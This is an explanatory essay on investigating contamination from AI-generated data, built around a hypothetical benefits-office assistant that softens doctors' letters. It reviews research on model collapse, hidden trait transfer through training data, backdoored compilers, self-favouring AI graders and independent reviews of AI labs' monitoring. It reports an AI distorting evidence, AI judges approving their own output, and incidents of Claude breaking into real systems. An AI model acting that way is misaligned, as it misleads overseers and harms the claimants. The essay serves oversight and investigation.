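Many early experiments discarded all the old data after each round of training. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared this with keeping the old data and adding each new batch to it. The researchers trained small language models on simple children's stories. Errors increased with each round when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. The researchers also proved, for a simple linear model, that accumulating data keeps the error below a fixed limit no matter how many rounds follow.

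Even with accumulated data, the error rose slowly in a test with photographs of faces. The models continued to generate both men and women but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories. Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023) likewise found in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* that fresh data slowed the loss of diversity but didn't stop it. Diversity fell by 22% over 50 generations when their dataset kept growing, and by about 36% when they added little or no fresh data.

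### How much real data is enough?

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, give an exact condition for bell-curve models whose developers keep all their data and can't tell which of it is real. The condition uses a product calculated for each round, which is the real share of the new batch times the new batch's share of all the data so far. The model approaches the truth if and only if these products add up to infinity over endless rounds.

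If every batch is the same size, each new batch's share of all the data shrinks roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series is infinite, and so is 1% of it, so 1% real data in every batch is enough for the model to reach the truth. The fraction of real data in each batch can even fall towards zero if it falls slowly enough, for example in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the round. If it falls as 1/√t, the sum is finite and the model never reaches the truth. With no new real data, the error persists but stays within a fixed limit.

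"Enough" here means after an unlimited number of rounds. If less than half of each batch is generated, the error in the mean shrinks at the same rate as with purely real data. Above half, it shrinks much more slowly. Halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data when 90% is generated, and about 10¹⁵ times as much when 99% is. Sorting real data from generated data then becomes very valuable. In a pool of a million samples where 90% to 95% of each batch is generated, keeping only the real ones would be worth roughly a thousandfold increase in the number of real samples.

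The benefits office can do much of this sorting because it knows the assistant wrote the summaries and doctors wrote the letters. Sorting is harder for developers who collect text from the web. The minimum share of human data for language models is still an open question. *Preventing Model Collapse* (Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) points out that an earlier lower bound can become meaningless for very large models, and derives a different one.

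Counting the outputs in each category can also give false reassurance. Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026), in *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, trained image generators on pictures of clothing in which bags were rare. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the generated pictures as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share. The random disturbances added to the generated data between rounds had pushed other items into the bag category and scattered the genuine bags. In the office, the share of summaries about severe back pain could stay constant while fewer of them described anyone who couldn't stand for ten minutes.

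Their main contribution is a way to predict such losses without running the whole sequence. They train many models for a single round, each on data with a different number of rare examples, and record what each model generates. They then calculate how likely each number is to occur in the next round's data and chain these probabilities together. For nine of ten kinds of model tested on simple two-dimensional data, the predicted risk of losing the rare core after six rounds was off by an average of 2.6 to 5.7 percentage points. For the tenth, it was off by 16.4 points because that model's behaviour changed from round to round. The office could use this method to decide whether a planned round of tuning was safe, but not to find out what earlier rounds had removed.

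### Letting the model check its own work

Developers could filter generated data before training on it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) compared three policies for models that write computer programs: training on everything, on programs that passed fixed outside checks (such as whether the code compiles), or on programs that the model itself rated highly. Every model ended below its starting point under every policy. Outside checks kept the code runnable and sometimes slowed the decline, but couldn't ensure that the code did what it was supposed to do. In the clearest failure of self-review, the model's approval scores rose while the share of correct programs fell.

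Suppose 60% of a model's programs are correct. If an outside check passes all of these and a quarter of the faulty ones, the next training set contains 60 correct programs for every 10 faulty ones, so 86% are correct. If the model checks its own programs instead and passes nearly all of them, the share stays at about 60%. For the same reason, the contractor should compare the summaries with the original letters instead of asking the assistant to grade them.

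Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list other defences. Developers can keep the share of real data high, filter out generated text that carries a watermark (a hidden statistical mark), or adjust the training procedure. They can also watch for early signs of collapse, such as fewer distinct phrases and worse results on rare subjects, and return to an earlier model if they see them. Except for returning to an earlier model, these measures prevent collapse but do not reverse it. Xie and Hu consider recovery nearly impossible once a model has collapsed.

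### Is collapse likely in practice?

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the popular fear that future models will be useless is based on a misreading of the research. They examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, and the loss of rare data. In one of Alemohammad and colleagues' experiments, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The model had collapsed by the first definition but not by the second, and two teams drew opposite conclusions from the experiment.

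Schaeffer and colleagues also consider the most alarming experiments unrealistic, because developers don't delete existing data after training a model. They collect more and filter it better each time. In one simple mathematical model, the number of training rounds before total collapse grows in proportion to the amount of data multiplied by its variety. For a dataset the size of the public web, total collapse would take trillions of rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues still expect some rare data to be lost, but say it's unclear how much or how quickly.

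Large models have kept improving since these warnings, which suggests that total collapse isn't imminent. This is weaker evidence about rare cases, because an average score can rise while results for an uncommon illness get worse. Human writing is also a shrinking share of new text. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) reports that websites now publish as many AI-generated articles as human-written ones. Turgeman and Tirer's bell-curve model begins to slow down at about that proportion, although web text comes from many different models and developers don't use all of it.

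The reassuring results apply less well to the benefits office than to a large AI company. A contractor could tune a model on each month's summaries and discard the previous month's, a practice that Schaeffer and colleagues call unrealistic for the whole web. The office's data are also much narrower, and an illness with 40 claims a year contributes only three or four files a month.

### When a system reads its own documents

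Druck and Smith mainly study retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model searches for documents and bases its answer on them. Their experiments involve no retraining, so they are closer to what the benefits office did.

The researchers started with open questions, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are, and the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI had cited in reply. A model answered each question ten times from these pages. The researchers then had a model expand one or more of the answers into an online article, added it to the sources or replaced an original page with it, and asked again. In 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%), the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In one experiment, the share of answer pairs that were paraphrases of each other rose from 22% to 89%. The answers did not narrow in this way when the researchers added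 no such articles.

A single article could start the process because the models cited their own writing more often than other sources, even after the researchers controlled for quality. The answers also changed. One streamer went from appearing in half the answers about Twitch to appearing in all of them, while another who had appeared frequently disappeared. When the researchers repeated the simulation nine times, different names remained each time, so the final answer is a poor guide to the original mixture.

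The simulations leave out new human writing, which would presumably slow the narrowing. They also leave out questions with one correct answer, such as whether a letter mentions a ten-minute limit. "Why do so many back claims fail?" has no single correct answer. If the assistant writes a briefing on that question from its own summaries, and staff file it where the assistant can find it, the next briefing may rest on both the summaries and the first briefing.

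Contamination in the assistant's search index is much easier to reverse than changes to its weights. The office can remove the summaries, briefings and memo from the index and leave the doctors' letters, so the assistant will read clean sources the next time someone asks. But the office still has to trace everything that derives from the summaries.

### Traits hidden in harmless-looking data

If the contractor wants to tune a new assistant on the old summaries, first deleting every summary that softens the evidence might not be enough. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) suggests why. In its experiment, a "teacher" model that had been given a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a "student" model tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The same method could pass on misaligned behaviour through data that looked harmless.

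The transfer worked only when teacher and student came from the same base model. One hypothesis is that a model's outputs are entangled, so a change that makes "owl" more likely also makes certain numbers slightly more likely. Training a student with the same starting weights to produce those numbers would then make "owl" more likely too. In a model with different weights, the same numbers would have no particular connection with owls.

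*Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. According to Nature Asia's summary, the mechanism is still unclear and the traits were simple ones, such as favourite animals and trees.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) questions how robust the effect is. LoRA reduces the computing resources needed for tuning by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional ones. The rank setting determines how many are added. The effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when the researchers tuned all the weights. It also depended on the instructions given to the student. One student was tuned on numbers generated by a teacher that had been told to love wolves. With the same standard instructions as during tuning, it mentioned wolves in 50% of its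 answers about favourite animals, compared with 9% before tuning. Without those instructions, it mentioned them in 13%.

These tests covered models with public weights. Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues couldn't check whether the same explanation applies to those models. A contractor who uses such a service can't rule the effect out.

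The office's safest option is to tune the new assistant on doctors' letters and summaries written by people. If it has to use the old summaries, it should choose a different base model, which blocks the hidden route as far as anyone knows. The visible route would remain, because any model trained on "reports some difficulty with prolonged standing" as the correct summary of the warehouse worker's letter will learn to soften letters, whatever its base.

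### What each remedy restores

| Remedy | What it requires | What it restores |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining from a clean checkpoint | A saved model from before the contamination, and clean data | Roughly the model that clean data would have produced |
| Unlearning | A description or examples of what to remove | A model that no longer shows the unwanted content in tests |
| Learning from trusted and untrusted data together | A few trusted records, and an unaltered portion among the rest | An estimate of what the unaltered data look like |
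| A reference model trained only on old text | Enough text from before the chosen date | Nothing in the contaminated model, but something to compare it with |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights. Retraining from one is like replaying an agent's session from a clean saved state, and it's the only one of these remedies that removes every effect of the contaminated data on the weights. It also removes anything useful the model has learned since the checkpoint, so if the law changed in the sixth month, the contractor has to teach the assistant the new rules again from clean documents. As with replay, any distrust of rural clinics that the assistant learned during its development will remain.

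Unlearning tries to remove something from a model's existing weights without retraining from scratch. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (Wilkens, 2026) reviews it because literary scholars have a similar problem. To study how fiction would have developed without James Joyce, they would need a model that wrote as if Joyce had never existed. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich largely erased Harry Potter from a language model with about an hour of further training on one processor. But in 2024, Maini and colleagues used a benchmark to show that no existing method produced a model that behaved as if it had never seen the data. Harry Potter is also an easier target than a habit of understatement, since a tester can ask about its names and places. If the office trained its assistant to stop writing "some difficulty", the assistant could switch to another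 understatement, such as "moderate discomfort".

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Moses Charikar, Jacob Steinhardt and Gregory Valiant, 2017) offers the third remedy, for cases where most of the data may be false. Suppose 30% of a set of severity scores are genuine, nobody knows which, and an opponent chose the rest. The scores might form three clusters of similar size, around 4, 6 and 8. The scores alone can't show which cluster is genuine, because the opponent can make a false one look just as convincing. But only a few clusters can each contain 30% of the scores, so an algorithm can produce a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. A small trusted set can then identify the right candidate. If 20 scores confirmed directly with doctors average 7.7, the genuine cluster is the one around 8.

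Investigators therefore need far fewer trusted records than they would if they estimated everything from those records alone. But the method assumes that some of the data are untouched and reasonably similar to each other, and that the trusted records come from the same population as the untouched data. It suits a mixture of honest and invented scores, but not a dataset in which the assistant lowered every score by one point. That dataset would contain no genuine cluster, and the trusted records would match none of the candidates exactly.

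Models trained only on old text avoid generated data altogether. Wilkens describes one by Levine and colleagues with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. Training from scratch seems to matter, since when other researchers tuned a modern model on period prose, its output fooled simple automated judges but not human experts. Even with pre-1931 sources, keeping out all later material is difficult in practice.

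A model whose training data end in 1930 would know nothing about modern disability benefits, so the office would want one whose data end in 2021 or early 2022. Investigators could compare its summaries of letters with the assistant's, or measure which of the office's current phrases it predicts unusually poorly. Some of the differences would come from new forms or a change in the law rather than from the assistant's influence. An older model would probably also make more mistakes, so if its summary of the warehouse worker's letter differed from the assistant's, investigators would still have to read the letter.

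## Who, and which tools, can be trusted to investigate?

One person can compare the warehouse worker's letter with its summary in a few minutes. For 100,000 claims, investigators will want software to do most of the reading and people who know the office to tell them where to look. The most readily available help comes from the assistant, from the contractor's engineers, who keep the logs, and from the caseworkers, whose memories of what they used to think are weak evidence.

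All of them may pass on the distortion. If the assistant softened letters because it treats "ten minutes at a time" as mild, it will approve its own summaries for the same reason. Hiring someone to review the assistant's check doesn't help if that person uses the same logs and relies on the same engineers to interpret them. Computer security has a classic example of this regress and a partial answer to it.

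### A tool that hides its own alteration

A compiler is a program that translates source code, which programmers can read, into machine code, which computers run and almost nobody reads. Ken Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture from 1984, explained how to corrupt one without leaving a trace in any source code:

1. Alter the compiler so that whenever it compiles the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that works for every account. The login program's source code stays clean, but anyone who reads the compiler's source code will see the trick.
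2. Add a second alteration. Programmers compile each new version of a compiler with the previous one, so make the compiler recognise its own source code and insert both alterations into the new version.
3. Compile this once, then delete both alterations from the source code.

From then on, the altered compiler turns clean source code into another altered compiler. An inspector could read every line of both programs' source code and find nothing wrong. Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" makes untrusted code safe.

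According to *Trusting Trust*, the programmer thaliaarchi's notes on the lecture, Thompson really did this. Colleagues noticed only because a bug in the hidden code made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself.

Something similar could happen in the benefits office without any secret code. Suppose the contractor edits the assistant's instructions in the first month, tunes it every month on the assistant's own summaries, and restores the original instructions in the ninth month. An investigator who then reads the instructions will find nothing wrong, but the assistant will still soften letters because it learned to from those summaries.

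### Comparing with a second compiler

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a test that can expose Thompson's trick. The investigator needs the suspect compiler (A), A's source code, and a second compiler (T) that other people wrote.

1. *Compile A's source code with A.* The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, for example because the compiler puts the date in everything it produces, the investigator has to fix that first.
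2. *Compile A's source code with T.* Call the result B. Its machine code will differ from A's, much as two translators of one book choose different words. But if nobody has tampered with A or T, A and B will behave in the same way, because both carry out the same source code.
3. *Compile A's source code with B.* Call the result C.
4. *Compare C with A, bit by bit.*

If A is clean, C and A are identical, because two programs that behave alike produce the same output from the same input. If A contains Thompson's hidden alterations, nothing should make T insert them into B, so B is clean. C is then clean too, so it doesn't match A.

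T can be slow and full of unrelated bugs, as long as it compiles A's source code correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden alterations as A. If T does contain them, they pass to B and then to C, and the test wrongly clears A. An attacker therefore has to corrupt every compiler that an investigator might choose as T. This limits the regress, since investigators don't need a perfect tool, only one without the suspect compiler's flaw.

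A match proves only that the compiler corresponds to its source code, so somebody still has to read that code. A mismatch doesn't prove an attack. When Wheeler tried the method on a small C compiler in the earlier *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, the first mismatches came from ordinary defects.

The office can't copy the last step exactly, because two honest AI models will summarise the same letter in different words. Investigators have to judge whether a difference matters, and the checker they use to do so may have a bias of its own.

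### AI models as checkers

Researchers often use language models to grade other models' answers, and have found that many graders favour their own. *UDA* (2025) compared how models rated their own answers on a public benchmark with how other models rated those answers. The gap ranged from −38% for the model harshest on itself to +90% for the most generous. Large models tended to favour their own answers even when the names were hidden, and did so less when the real names were shown.

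*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) tested a task closer to the benefits office's. In its simulations, applicants whose CVs were written by the same model that screened them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

A model might also prefer its own answers because they are better, so some studies adjust for quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) notes that one of these studies still found a preference for models from the same family. The paper also cites research linking the bias to how easily a model can predict a text. A model closely related to the assistant might rate "reports some difficulty with prolonged standing" highly just because it would have written the same thing.

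Investigators can reduce this risk by using a model from another developer and asking it for facts instead of ratings. For example, they can ask "Does the letter give a time limit for standing, and does the summary repeat it?" instead of "Is this a good summary?" The answer to the first question depends less on taste, and a person can check it.

Models from different developers can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined hundreds of models and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, had no publicly known connection but gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both missed. More accurate models had more errors in common, so investigators who use the two best models as checkers may not get two independent opinions.

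Voting among models doesn't solve this either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models answered correctly, but the vote couldn't identify which.

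### What a shared blind spot costs

Suppose the assistant distorted 1,000 summaries, and each of two checkers misses 10% of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second checker catches about 90 of the 100 that the first one missed, so together they miss about 1%. If both miss the same 100, the second checker catches nothing that the first one missed.

Most pairs will be somewhere in between. If ρ is the correlation between the two checkers' misses, the share that both miss is

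0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9

This is 1% when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5 and 10% when it is 1.

Shared blind spots also make a search look more complete than it is. Investigators can estimate the total number of distorted summaries by multiplying the two checkers' counts and dividing by the number that both found. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by catching, marking and catching again.

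| | Independent mistakes | Same blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Found by each checker | 900 | 900 |
| Found by both | 810 | 900 |
| Missed by both | 10 | 100 |
| Estimated total | 1,000 | 900 |

In the second column, the checkers agree perfectly, which under the formula suggests that they found everything. Investigators reassured by agreement would be most confident when the second checker was useless.

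They can measure how much the checkers' mistakes overlap by planting errors. Suppose they soften 200 summaries by hand and mix them in with the others, and each checker misses 20 of them. If the checkers' mistakes were independent, both would miss about two of the same summaries. If both miss the same 15, ρ is about 0.7 and the second checker adds little. The test covers only the kinds of distortion they thought to plant.

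A search by Anthropic included a small test of this sort by accident. Anthropic's first scan for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems missed some transcripts, so it ran a second search of about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but a search that caught only half of such incidents would still find all four one time in sixteen. All four also occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, so finding them is weaker evidence that the search would catch other kinds of incidents.

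### Rechecking everything from one source

Investigators can also use people who know the subject and had no part in the suspect work. Linux developers did this in 2021. Researchers at the University of Minnesota had used false identities to submit deliberately faulty changes to the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to see whether reviewers would catch the faults. When more questionable submissions arrived from the university in spring 2021, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading maintainer, banned the university from contributing.

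Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board then re-reviewed 435 changes linked to the university. It found that 349 were correct, 39 needed fixing, 25 had already been fixed by later work, and 12 no longer mattered. Most of the remaining ten were made before the research group existed. Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* reports that the board also concluded that developers had caught or ignored all the deliberately faulty submissions. The 64 faulty changes that did get in, including the 25 already fixed, therefore seem to have been ordinary mistakes. They make up about 15% of the total, but nobody can tell whether that is unusual without an equally strict review of another contributor's work.

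The review was possible because the kernel's history records who submitted each change, and an expert can judge a change without knowing why someone wrote it. It still took a lot of labour. TechRadar's *More than 80 Linux devs called on to help to fix 'mess'* reports that Kroah-Hartman thanked more than 80 developers for helping with the review and repairs, roughly one for every five changes. The benefits office couldn't find enough people to review 100,000 claims at that ratio.

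The outsiders also missed four patches that a visiting student had sent from a personal email account that wasn't on the board's list. The university reported them when it confirmed the board's findings (University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021)). The board had no easy way to connect the account with the university, but the research team knew whose it was.

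### When the institution controls the evidence

The university had apologised and wanted the matter settled. The British Post Office had much more to lose. Between 1999 and 2015, it relied on records from its Horizon accounting system to prosecute hundreds of sub-postmasters, who ran local branches under contract, for offences such as theft and fraud. In many cases, software faults had caused the shortfalls that the records showed.

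The law made these records hard to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal case in England and Wales had to show that the computer had been working properly. After Parliament repealed that rule, courts presumed that a computer was working unless there was evidence that it wasn't. A sub-postmaster could see that the accounts didn't balance, but not why. The records that might have explained it belonged to the Post Office and to Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon.

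In 2012, the Post Office, MPs and a campaign group brought in two forensic accountants, Ron Warmington and Ian Henderson of the firm Second Sight. Their contract was with the Post Office. Their interim report of July 2013 noted three bugs in Horizon and failures in business processes, according to the news site Post Office Scandal. It also said they had so far found no evidence of system-wide problems with the software. The Post Office used that statement to defend Horizon, although the statement is weak evidence if the investigators couldn't see the relevant files.

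Second Sight could interview sub-postmasters and study individual complaints, but it depended on the Post Office for internal documents. Henderson later told a public inquiry that the Post Office had withheld documents without justification and was "constantly sabotaging" the work (BBC's *Post Office sabotaged Horizon probe, says investigator*). He also said that the Post Office's chief executive, Paula Vennells, had tried to steer the firm away from investigating possible miscarriages of justice. The Post Office ended Second Sight's contract in 2015.

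Sub-postmasters then sued, and their technical expert obtained Fujitsu's internal records of known errors. In December 2019, more than six years after the interim report, the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. It also found that Fujitsu staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had long denied. The accountants had been independent and competent, but until the lawsuit nobody could force the Post Office to hand over the information it held.

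Late disclosure can harm an investigation in a similar way to refusal. In 2024, the government appointed the forensic firm Kroll to investigate Capture, software that the Post Office had used before Horizon. Computer Weekly's *Late evidence in Post Office Capture investigation could not be reviewed* reports that Kroll got access to some datasets too late to search them for its report.

A claimant at the benefits office is in much the same position as a sub-postmaster. The warehouse worker has the denial notice, while the office has the summary and the contractor may have the only logs. If the office presumes its summaries are accurate until a claimant proves otherwise, few claimants will be able to prove an error. The office should have to show that a disputed summary matches the letter. Investigators should get a complete copy of the archive on their first day, and neither the office nor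 the contractor should be able to end the investigators' contract because of what they find.

### What outsiders learn from withheld material

AI companies face a similar problem when outsiders review their safety claims. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against human intentions. The three reviewers work for METR, which published the review in October. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

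The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough. But examples found only in the internal version suggested to them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied. Someone with only the public report could have checked every argument in it and still come away too confident. A company's report also can't reveal problems that the company has missed. In an earlier review that also drew on other material, METR (2026) noted some minor misaligned behaviour that Anthropic's assessment hadn't caught.

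In November, METR published the results of a much deeper investigation, this time of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It says the redactions were meant to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

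With more access, the reviewers had learned more, but the public had to take more of their findings on trust. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this arrangement. Some safety information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so the company shows it to evaluators, who publish their reasoning and conclusions. It wants evaluators to be expert and independent, so they cannot own shares in the company. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, objects that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control, so even an honest evaluator's verdict depends on choices that others need to examine.

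The benefits office has less reason for secrecy than an AI company. It has to protect claimants' medical details, but it can remove names and publish the method, the counts and the contractor's instructions. If it withholds anything else, the investigators should at least be free to say so, and to say whether their conclusions depend on the withheld material.

### Using insiders without relying on them

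A team with no connection to the office would lack useful inside knowledge. It would need weeks to learn the office's codes and forms, and might never discover that one old scanner drops the third page of long letters. The clerk who runs the scanner could tell them in a minute. The contractor's engineers know which version of the assistant ran in which month, and a caseworker may know that colleagues keep a private folder of model denials. If investigators refuse to talk to any of these people, they protect themselves from being misled but may search the wrong files.

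Investigators can use insiders to widen the search while keeping control of what to exclude. If the clerk is wrong about the scanner, the investigators waste a day checking its letters, but if an engineer wrongly assures them that the small claims aren't worth checking, they could miss everything the contractor wanted to hide. So when an insider suggests somewhere to look, they should follow it up even on fairly weak evidence, but accept a reason not to look only if they can confirm it from a source the insider doesn't control. Outsiders should draw the random sample, keep the copies of the files and make the final judgements.

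Suppose an engineer says the logs for the fourth month were lost when the contractor moved to a new server. The company that hosted the old server can confirm the date of the move and may still have a backup. If it has no record of a move that month, investigators have reason to doubt the engineer's explanation, which is more useful to know than most of what was in the logs. If it confirms the move but has no backup, they still can't assume the fourth month was like the third, because the assistant wrote the briefing behind the memo in the fourth month.
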